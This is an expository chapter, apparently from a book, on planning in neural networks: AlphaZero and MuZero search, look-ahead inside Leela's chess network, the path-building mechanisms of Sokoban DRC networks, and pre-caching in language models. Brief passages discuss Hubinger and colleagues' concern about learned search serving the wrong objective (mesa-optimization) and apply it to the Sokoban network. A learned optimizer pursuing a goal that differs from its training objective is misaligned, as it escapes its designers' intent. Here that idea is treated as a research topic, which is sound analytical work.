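A network that imitates a planner can also guide the planner's search. If the guidance makes the search stronger, the network can learn from the stronger search and then guide it even better. DeepMind, Google's AI research company, used this loop in AlphaZero, which it introduced in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and from games against itself, without using human games.

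### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero's network takes a position and has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head predicts the result of the game. Before each move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search, with the value head's estimates in place of random games. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + cP(s, a)√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

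where Q is the average result and N the number of visits, as in UCT, and P is the policy head's probability. A move with a high P gets visits early, but it keeps getting them only if its results are good. After the game, training adjusts the policy head towards each move's share of the visits, and the value head towards the actual result.

Suppose the policy head gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3, but simulations average 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. If c is 1, B gets about 72 of the first 100 visits. If the network learns each search's visit shares exactly, B gets about 91 visits in the next search and about 98 in the one after that. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as repeatedly using search to create a stronger player and then training the network to copy it.

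This is close to policy iteration, with search improving the policy in each round. Policy iteration's guarantee of improvement doesn't carry over, because the values are a network's estimates and the search may never try some moves. If B had started with a probability of 0.001 and the program treated unvisited moves as losses, it would not have tried B until about the 160,000th simulation. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the probabilities at the root during training.

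In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program with the same basic design, still depend on search once trained. A lead of 200 points in Elo, the rating scale for chess strength, means an expected score of about 76%.

| Program | Policy head only | Value head only | With 400 simulations per move |
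|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With only the value head, a program looks one move ahead: it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result. A full search added another 440 to 480 points. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a larger range for a single network, from 1,658 with the policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. These programs plan by Garfinkel's test, because extra thinking time improves their moves.

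### MuZero and value equivalence

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, uses a learned world model instead. One part of the network turns the board into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. A third gives the policy and value for a hidden state, so the search can continue without generating another board position.

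MuZero trains the model by running five consecutive recorded moves through it and adjusting all three parts so that their predictions match the rewards, values and visit shares from the recorded game. This objective does not require the hidden state to describe the board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess, and it also learned to play Atari video games, where it had no rules to use in its search.

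Christopher Grimm and colleagues had a general explanation for why such a model can be enough, which they called the value-equivalence principle. If R(s, a) is the expected reward, a model with rewards R̃ and transition probabilities P̃ is value-equivalent to the real environment when

R̃(s, a) + γΣ P̃(s′ | s, a)v(s′) = R(s, a) + γΣ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

for every state and action and for every function v in some chosen set. The full definition also restricts the policies, so the model may be wrong about actions that none of them takes. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same result from the Bellman equation with either model.

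For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a room worth 0 or a room worth 1. A model could predict that the action always leads to a nonexistent third room worth 0.5 and still give it the right value. But if a larger reward then made the first room worth 3, the action would be worth 2, and the model would still give 0.5. Grimm and colleagues showed that fewer models qualify as value-equivalent as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true model remains. A value-equivalent model is therefore easier to learn than an accurate one but less useful for a new goal.

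In 2023, Jinke He and colleagues reported a similar limit in MuZero. Its model was poor at evaluating policies that had not appeared in training, which restricted how much planning could improve the current policy. The policy head partly compensates by directing the search to moves for which the model is more accurate. In 2021, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero's planning was most useful during training, where it supplied better targets and experience to learn from. Shallow, simple searches did about as well as more elaborate ones, except in the hardest reasoning tasks.

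### Strong chess without search

If planning is most useful in training, an agent might be able to play without it. To test how far this could go, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. The program is an agent with stored action values, but it stores them in a network instead of a table.

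The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network had not memorized the answers.

But against other programs its rating was only 2299, while that version of Stockfish reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish them, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The ratings of the two groups of players may also not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer to call such networks masters instead of grandmasters, because nobody has tested them in games with long thinking times.

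Some of the failures have simple explanations in the theory of MDPs. A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the present position. Its input therefore leaves out part of the state, and it can't detect when a repetition is coming. The network also had trouble finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the program might start one winning plan and then switch to another. The same would happen in the corridor with no discounting, because every cell would have a value of 1 and an agent that compared only these values would have no reason to walk towards the reward.

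Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to fix the second problem. When both the network and Stockfish estimated a winning chance above 99% for each of the network's five best moves, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. The rated program therefore used some search, but only in positions it was already winning.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the network also drops towards amateur level at Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. A search program given the same rules could still work out what each move leads to.

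Smaller versions of the network provide some evidence on Garfinkel's claim that eight layers are far too few for a search. Ruoss and colleagues trained these versions at different depths with the same number of weights. Networks with 8 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, compared with 81.3% for 16 layers and 79.5% for 32. Those with two layers solved 54.7%, and those with four solved 40.5%. Strong play evidently doesn't require great depth, but this doesn't show that eight layers are enough for a search, since the networks may not have been searching.

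Later networks without search are somewhat stronger. Monroe and colleagues trained a transformer with 191 million weights on Leela's search results. On a scale where Ruoss and colleagues' largest network rated 2299, it reached 2374 with the policy head alone and 2466 when it used the value head to compare moves. The policy version needed less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation per move. In October 2026, *CHSM8* rated several public models against Stockfish. The 2024 transformers were still among the strongest without search, and the best of them rated 2584.

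Engines that search are still well ahead of networks alone, so the amortization gap in chess remains large. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026, though these come from a different group of opponents. To find out whether the networks look ahead, researchers have had to examine their activations.

### The square of the third move

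An early attempt to find planning inside an AlphaZero-style chess network looked for board positions that the network might be considering. The researcher trained a decoder to reconstruct the current board from the network's early activations, then applied it to later layers. The method had worked on a small network that predicted the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. In the chess network, it mostly produced the current board with pieces added or removed at random, and only sometimes showed a valid queen move. The researcher doubted that this ruled out planning, because the network might represent future positions more abstractly. That doubt is reasonable, since MuZero searches and its hidden states don't have to encode boards.

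Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves instead of future boards. They studied Leela's policy network without its search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They kept 22,500 puzzles that had a single best line of play and that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4.

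Activation patching required a second, nearly identical board. The researchers looked for small changes, such as adding or removing one piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

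They also found how this information reaches the first move. An attention head is a part of a transformer that passes information between positions, which here are squares. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one connection to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together.

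Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In the example, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. When Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the relevant piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the study's best evidence that the network evaluates a future move by its consequences.

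A probe that received the first move's landing square predicted the third move's with 92% accuracy. The same type of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what the trained network had learned.

The three kinds of evidence agree well, but they come from an unusual set of positions. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Patching showed no comparable role for the opponent's move, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along one line, since they did not test whether it compares several.

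Another possible explanation is that the network recognizes a familiar attack, in which a knight on g6 and an open path to h4 mean checkmate. Patching h4 would harm such a network too, because it would also need information about that square. The piece heads make this explanation less plausible, but they don't exclude it.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe found some information about the seventh move, but its accuracy was low, and the seventh move seems to be near the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

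Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found was most important when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved to a different square. This held for the pattern in moves one to three and in moves three to five, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each distance. The head was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in lines that did not.

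To look for alternative lines, Cruz took 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This result shows that later moves in both lines can affect the decision. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the probability of one leading move will raise that of the other.

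A newer Leela network seems to compute its candidate moves largely in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activations into thousands of simpler features and identified those that most affected each move. The two most probable moves in a position shared only about 7% of their most influential features. In positions where the network clearly favoured one move, the features for each move strongly affected one another but hardly affected those for other moves.

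If each of these separate computations follows a line of play and predicts its result, the network generates and evaluates several plans, then selects one through its final probabilities. That would meet Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search. But a network without look-ahead could also score moves separately. Cruz acknowledges that his experiments can't determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

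### Right answers that disappear

Even if a network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) used the logit lens to work out which move the Leela network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose after each layer. This method switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes the current activations to the policy head. The resulting moves made sense as chess. In one puzzle, early layers favoured captures, later ones favoured checks, and the final layer chose the correct knight sacrifice.

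In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues called forgotten puzzles, a middle layer produced the right answer but the final output was wrong. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required that Leela could finish each forgotten puzzle, giving every later winning move a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been played. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

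The obvious explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions, so they repeated the earlier experiments:

- Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers.
- Cutting the single connection from the third move's square to the first move's reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, this did more than cutting the rest of the head.
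- Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

Most effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the right move started with a lower probability, which could not fall as far. These effects show that look-ahead generally still works in forgotten puzzles, though not that it works in every one.

The right line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the right move is usually a check or a capture. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. It still solves 63.4% of the puzzles just before the final layer's last step, so the change usually comes very late.

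Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used an old version of Stockfish that has separate scores for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its moves would change a score on average,

Δc = Σ π(m)[c(s′) − c(s)],

where π(m) is the probability of move m, s′ is the position after it, and c is the score. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

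They then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. They calculated the steering vector from ordinary games and chose the layer and strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Steering recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Random vectors helped much less.

This is good evidence that safe play competes with the tactical solution, but the steering did more than recover forgotten solutions. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive would help even on these.

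Lin and colleagues found something similar in one position for the newer network. White could checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a quieter capture 35.8%. When they removed the activations that represented one of White's pawns, far from the checkmate, the checkmate's probability rose to 90.6%. They traced its low initial probability to features that overvalued defence.

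### An approximate planner with one objective

In the theory of amortized planning, a policy network gives a planner's answers plus some error. Forgotten puzzles are errors by this standard. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these positions, and the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. The training target would therefore have favored the right move, although these positions probably never occurred in training. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the second-to-last layer was closer to the search result than the final output was.

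But the theory doesn't predict that a network will compute the right answer and then replace it. The amortization gap would be the same if the network had never found the solution. To predict which positions the network will get wrong, we need to know what else it computes and how it combines the results.

Information-theoretic bounded rationality comes closer. The default policy could represent the habit of safe play, and the result of look-ahead would contribute to the utility of each move. A strong enough habit would then outweigh the utility of a winning sacrifice. This fits the final output fairly well, but in the theory more thinking takes an agent further from its default, whereas in the forgotten puzzles the later layers move back towards it.

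It is also hard to find a single objective that explains all of the network's outputs. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head assigns a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the one after the policy head's move. The value head has some advantage in this comparison, because it receives the board after the move and has less left to work out. Still, an observer who inferred Leela's objective from its moves would conclude that it sometimes favors safety over winning, while the same network's value head rates the winning move higher.

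The preference for safe play is probably useful in most positions. The final layer, where most of the forgetting happens, raises the network's rating from 1670 to 2268. The logit lens may underestimate the earlier layers, though, because the policy head was trained on the final layer's output. Miłosz and colleagues trained a newer Leela network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. They attribute the drop to training on positions from outside the network's own games.

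When Leela uses search, it recovers most forgotten solutions if it has enough time, because a few visits to a sacrifice can show that the move wins. A network that plays without search can't correct itself this way. The final layer makes search slower to find the solution in forgotten puzzles and faster in solved ones.

These results also complicate Hubinger and colleagues' concern that a learned search might serve the wrong objective. In Leela, look-ahead finds a winning move, but a tendency that usually helps the network win stops it from playing that move. The network therefore plays a different move from the one its look-ahead alone would lead a researcher to expect, and a researcher who saw only the move played would underestimate what the network had computed.

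## Sokoban networks trained without a model, from 2019

The chess networks learned from moves or evaluations that a search program had produced, so they had a planner to imitate. To find out whether reward alone can produce planning, researchers have mostly studied networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto target squares, but can't pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and the player can no longer solve the level unless that corner is a target.

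One wrong push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable, whereas setting off in the wrong direction in the corridor wastes only a few steps. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 floor, and there are 900,000 training levels, so memorizing solutions doesn't get an agent far. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning. An agent receives a reward of 10 for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, with a small penalty for every step. The reward for single boxes encourages it to push the nearest box first, even when this blocks the way for another.

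### Thinking before the first move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on these levels by model-free reinforcement learning. They called the design DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM, and nothing in it is specific to planning. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square by applying a kernel, a small table of weights, to the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs its three layers in order three times before each move, making nine rounds of updates, and keeps its memory from one move to the next. A summary of the whole board also feeds into each round.

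After a billion training steps, the DRC network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large feedforward network solved 96%, an agent that simulated the future with a learned model solved 84%, and a network whose structure mirrors value iteration solved 56%. The DRC network also generalized well. It trained on levels with four boxes, but its solve rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points.

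Guez and colleagues kept the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network went on computing. The agent's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5% without any new information, so it meets Garfinkel's test for planning.

But waiting could also help a network that relies on fixed rules of thumb instead of plans. Kernels pass information only one square at a time, so such a network might need several rounds to take in a large board. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and asked whether we should refuse to call a network a planner if it imitates one almost perfectly. Their results can't distinguish such an imitator from a network that forms and evaluates plans, because doing so requires examining the network's internal computations.

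### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues did so with a DRC network of their own, using the three conditions for planning described earlier. They began by guessing what a plan might consist of. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Another predicted which side the agent would next step onto it from. Both did far better than probes that received only the board. A probe that read just the 32 numbers a layer stored for a square did nearly as well as one that also read its neighbours, so the network stores its plan for each square in that square's own numbers.

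When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. In others, the network changed which box it would push to which target. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several often grew at once. These are selected examples, but a measurement over 1,000 levels supports them. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later behaviour more and more closely.

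To test whether the plans influence action, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, averaged over five probes or five random vectors of similar size.

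| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first step of the long route, and the network filled in the rest, which is better evidence of planning than a single changed move would be. But the levels were simple and handmade, and the evidence that the network evaluates its plans still came mainly from watching it abandon bad ones.

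The plans also emerged in training alongside the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps, and the copies whose plans the probes could read best also gained the most from extra thinking time.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC network and found that a probe could predict more than 90% of its box pushes 50 steps in advance. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a penalty of 0.1.

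The researchers suspected that the agent circled to give itself more time to think. Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a plan is least complete. At the start of a circle, the plan that the probe read matched the agent's later pushes less well than at comparable moments elsewhere (a score of 51% against 68%), and during the circle it improved about 60% faster per step. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

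In a further experiment, they trained networks that could wait at a lower penalty than for moving. The lower the penalty for waiting, the more these networks waited, while the total number of steps they spent waiting or circling hardly changed. Most circles evidently give the network more time, though a few may still be accidental.

The extra time prevents hasty pushes. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in levels that it solved only with six extra thinking steps. The agent gives up some reward for a better decision, which is the trade-off that the value of computation describes. It seems to have learned from reward roughly when this is worthwhile, without being given a meta-level MDP to solve. The experiments don't show whether it stops thinking at the best moment.

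Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searched, because they couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was and because the levels that needed more thinking steps were not those in which A* expanded more nodes. They acknowledged that the network might be searching with a different heuristic.

### How the network builds a path

A year later, some of the same researchers went beyond probes and examined the weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. They identified 59 as path channels, which hold future moves. If a channel for "right" is high at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square. Other channels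 mark the agent's own movements or combine several directions.

The network has separate channels for the next ten or so steps and for later ones. These let it plan for two boxes to pass through the same square in different directions. The network represents the second push in a long-term channel until the first has happened, then transfers it to a short-term one.

The researchers tested these labels by erasing what a channel remembered from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

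They also changed activations to make the agent take a different action, and measured how often this worked:

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick the next action out of the plan | 98.9% |
| Channels for box and agent movements | 88.1% |
| Channels for box movements only | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movements only | 53.2% |
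| Activations along the older probe's direction for box movements | 82.5% |
| Activations along the older probe's direction for agent movements | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, because those channels hold only the next action. The scores for movement channels are more informative. Agent channels scored lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the scores also include moments when it is pushing one.

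The network builds a plan in the following steps.

1. **Starting a path.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extending it.** Other kernels copy each activation to the next square in the same direction, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. A weaker set of kernels lets a path turn, so paths go straight on where they can.
3. **Stopping it.** Walls, boxes and targets add negative values that keep a path from running through them.
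4. **Pruning it.** If a path ends at a wall, the kernels that extended it also carry the negative value back along it. The path fades and another can grow.
5. **Choosing between paths.** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of an empty row and the target is square 6, so the agent must push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. In an idealized version of the network, the channel for "right" is first active at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target. One round of extension adds squares 2 and 4, and the next adds square 3. Extending the path from the box alone would take four rounds instead of two. Value iteration also spread the reward through the corridor one cell per sweep, but only backwards from the goal.

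Pruning matters most for deciding whether the network evaluates its plans. In one large level, a path that started at the target went up to a wall, turned right and ran into a second wall. Negative values spread back from there, and the network found another turning that led to the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated the test in 512 levels, choosing moments when a planned push had lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses, such as competition between paths.

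They tested the competition in a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes appeared in the path channels at first, but within two steps one had suppressed the other. When they switched off the kernels between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used their knowledge of the mechanism to fix a failure. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls), and on much larger ones its paths faded before they connected. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. Because the network's output layers accept only one board size, a simple probe replaced them on these larger boards. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, that factor left the network stuck in a loop on a 40-by-40 board.

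The same structure appeared in four more networks trained from different random weights. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extended paths in both directions, and most showed clear competition between directions. The structure therefore doesn't depend on one training run, though it may be specific to this network design and to Sokoban.

### Comparison with bidirectional search

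The network resembles a textbook bidirectional search in some respects only:

| Bidirectional search | The network |
|---|---|
| Searches from both ends until the two meet | Extends paths from boxes and targets until they connect |
| Uses a model of what each action does | Has kernels that encode where a push takes a box, and negative values that rule out impossible pushes |
| Abandons dead ends | Erases them with negative values |
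| Treats each complete arrangement of the board as a state | Has no known counterpart, since each activation concerns one square |
| Keeps a list of states and picks the next to expand | Keeps no list and extends all paths at once |
| Can record the cost of each path | Has no known counterpart |
| Can guarantee a solution if one exists | Offers no guarantee |

Four boxes and a player can be arranged on an empty 8-by-8 floor in about 38 million ways, and a textbook search would treat each as a separate state. The path channels contain only 5,900 numbers, 59 for each of the 100 squares, but activations on single squares probably can't describe all the ways that moving one box affects the others.

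Without path costs, the network can choose a longer route over a shorter one. In one level, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. It seems to choose whichever path connects first, or more strongly. Paths grow one square at a time, so on an ordinary level the shorter path usually connects first, which looks like a preference for short routes.

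Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but the known mechanism doesn't explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

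The 2025 results show that the network holds several partial plans at once, tests whether each can reach its target, and selects between them. They show no separate estimate of how good each plan is. The strength of a path's activations partly serves as one, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a stored action value, but unlike the reward, it doesn't fall as the path gets longer. If search means comparing several plans and selecting the best, I'm inclined to call this a crude search, and it clearly satisfies the weaker conditions of Bush and colleagues.

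The 2025 paper presents the network as an example of mesa-optimization, the learned search that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about. The network does look for routes that serve a goal, and its preference among them differs slightly from the reward. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective represented inside the system. Here the goal is spread over kernels that start paths at targets and kernels that select the first path to connect, and it is debatable whether that counts as a represented objective. The difference from the reward is also harmless on ordinary levels.

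AI systems have since tried to work out for themselves how such a network plans. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained Sokoban network to Station, an environment in which six AI agents run experiments and read one another's papers. The agents had no internet access and weren't given the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung had divided those findings into 11 parts, and the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of them over three runs. They did best at probing and worse at interventions, and they missed that paths grow from both ends.

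This is a useful check that other investigators, starting from the same question, find similar representations. It isn't fully independent, since Chung also worked on the original study, which may have been in the models' training data. But simple recall is unlikely to explain the result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered less than 20%. The study adds no new mechanism to the account from 2025.

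### Must a capable agent have a world model?

The Sokoban network learned part of a world model that nobody gave it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must always learn one, in a particular sense. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can see the state.
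- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its policy involves no randomness.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate the probability P of any transition. The estimate P̂ satisfies

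|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a move in the corridor succeeds with probability 0.8 and the corridor never ends. The agent's goal is to try this move ten times, but its first action must commit it to predicting either "at most k" successes or "more than k". The probability of more than 7 successes is 0.68, and the probability of more than 8 is 0.38, so a competent agent bets on "more than k" when k is 7 and on "at most k" when k is 8. From this switch, we can infer that P is close to 0.8. The agent has to return to the same cell for every try, which is why the theorem assumes that it can get from any state to any other.

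If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for n = 101 and 0.006 for n = 10,001. Even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.18 for n = 101. The theorem doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

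They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to environments the agent can't fully observe and, when δ is below one half, to agents that act partly at random. He also showed that a narrower set of goals is enough. His version still requires every state to be reachable from every other.

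Sokoban doesn't meet that requirement, because no action can move a box out of a corner. The DRC network also pursues one fixed goal and can't accept the bets. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why this network learned how pushes move boxes.

Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer could recover the same probabilities from a huge lookup table of best actions, even though the table makes no predictions. Whoever filled it in must have known how the environment works, and the entries preserve that knowledge. The Sokoban network has only fragments of a transition model, but it uses them to extend and prune paths before it moves.

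## Planning ahead inside language models, from 2023

Training rewarded the Sokoban network for finishing levels, which favored looking ahead. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token of existing text, which does not obviously favor preparing later tokens. In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues nevertheless showed that a probe can predict later tokens, with some accuracy, from the activations at a single position. In ordinary text, this accuracy falls quickly with distance. Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency.

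Such predictions can succeed without any preparation. After "New", the activations that help predict "York" probably also help predict "City" one word later.

### Useful now or useful later

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, gave two explanations for why a language model's hidden states contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features that are useful for a later token but not for the next one. In breadcrumbs, the features most useful for the next token also happen to be useful for later ones.

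"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" (2024) changes the training to test whether a model computes things specifically for later use, or whether what it computes for the current prediction also happens to help later. Let ℓⱼ be the error in the prediction made at position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position i. For each position i, ordinary training adjusts the weights using the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over every j from i onwards, so a later error can change how the model processes an earlier word. Myopic training keeps only the term with j = i. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but it never learns to compute something there for later use.

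In an artificial task, a small transformer received a random number x at each step. It usually had to repeat the number, but sometimes it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrives makes the later sum easy but doesn't help with the current answer. When the sum was required 30% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache, or compute values early for later use, when a task requires it.

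Ordinary text requires much less pre-caching. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, myopic training raised the error from 3.28 to 3.40, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 11% on average. Without access to earlier words, the error was 5.33. Pre-caching became more important as model size increased, up to 2.8 billion weights.

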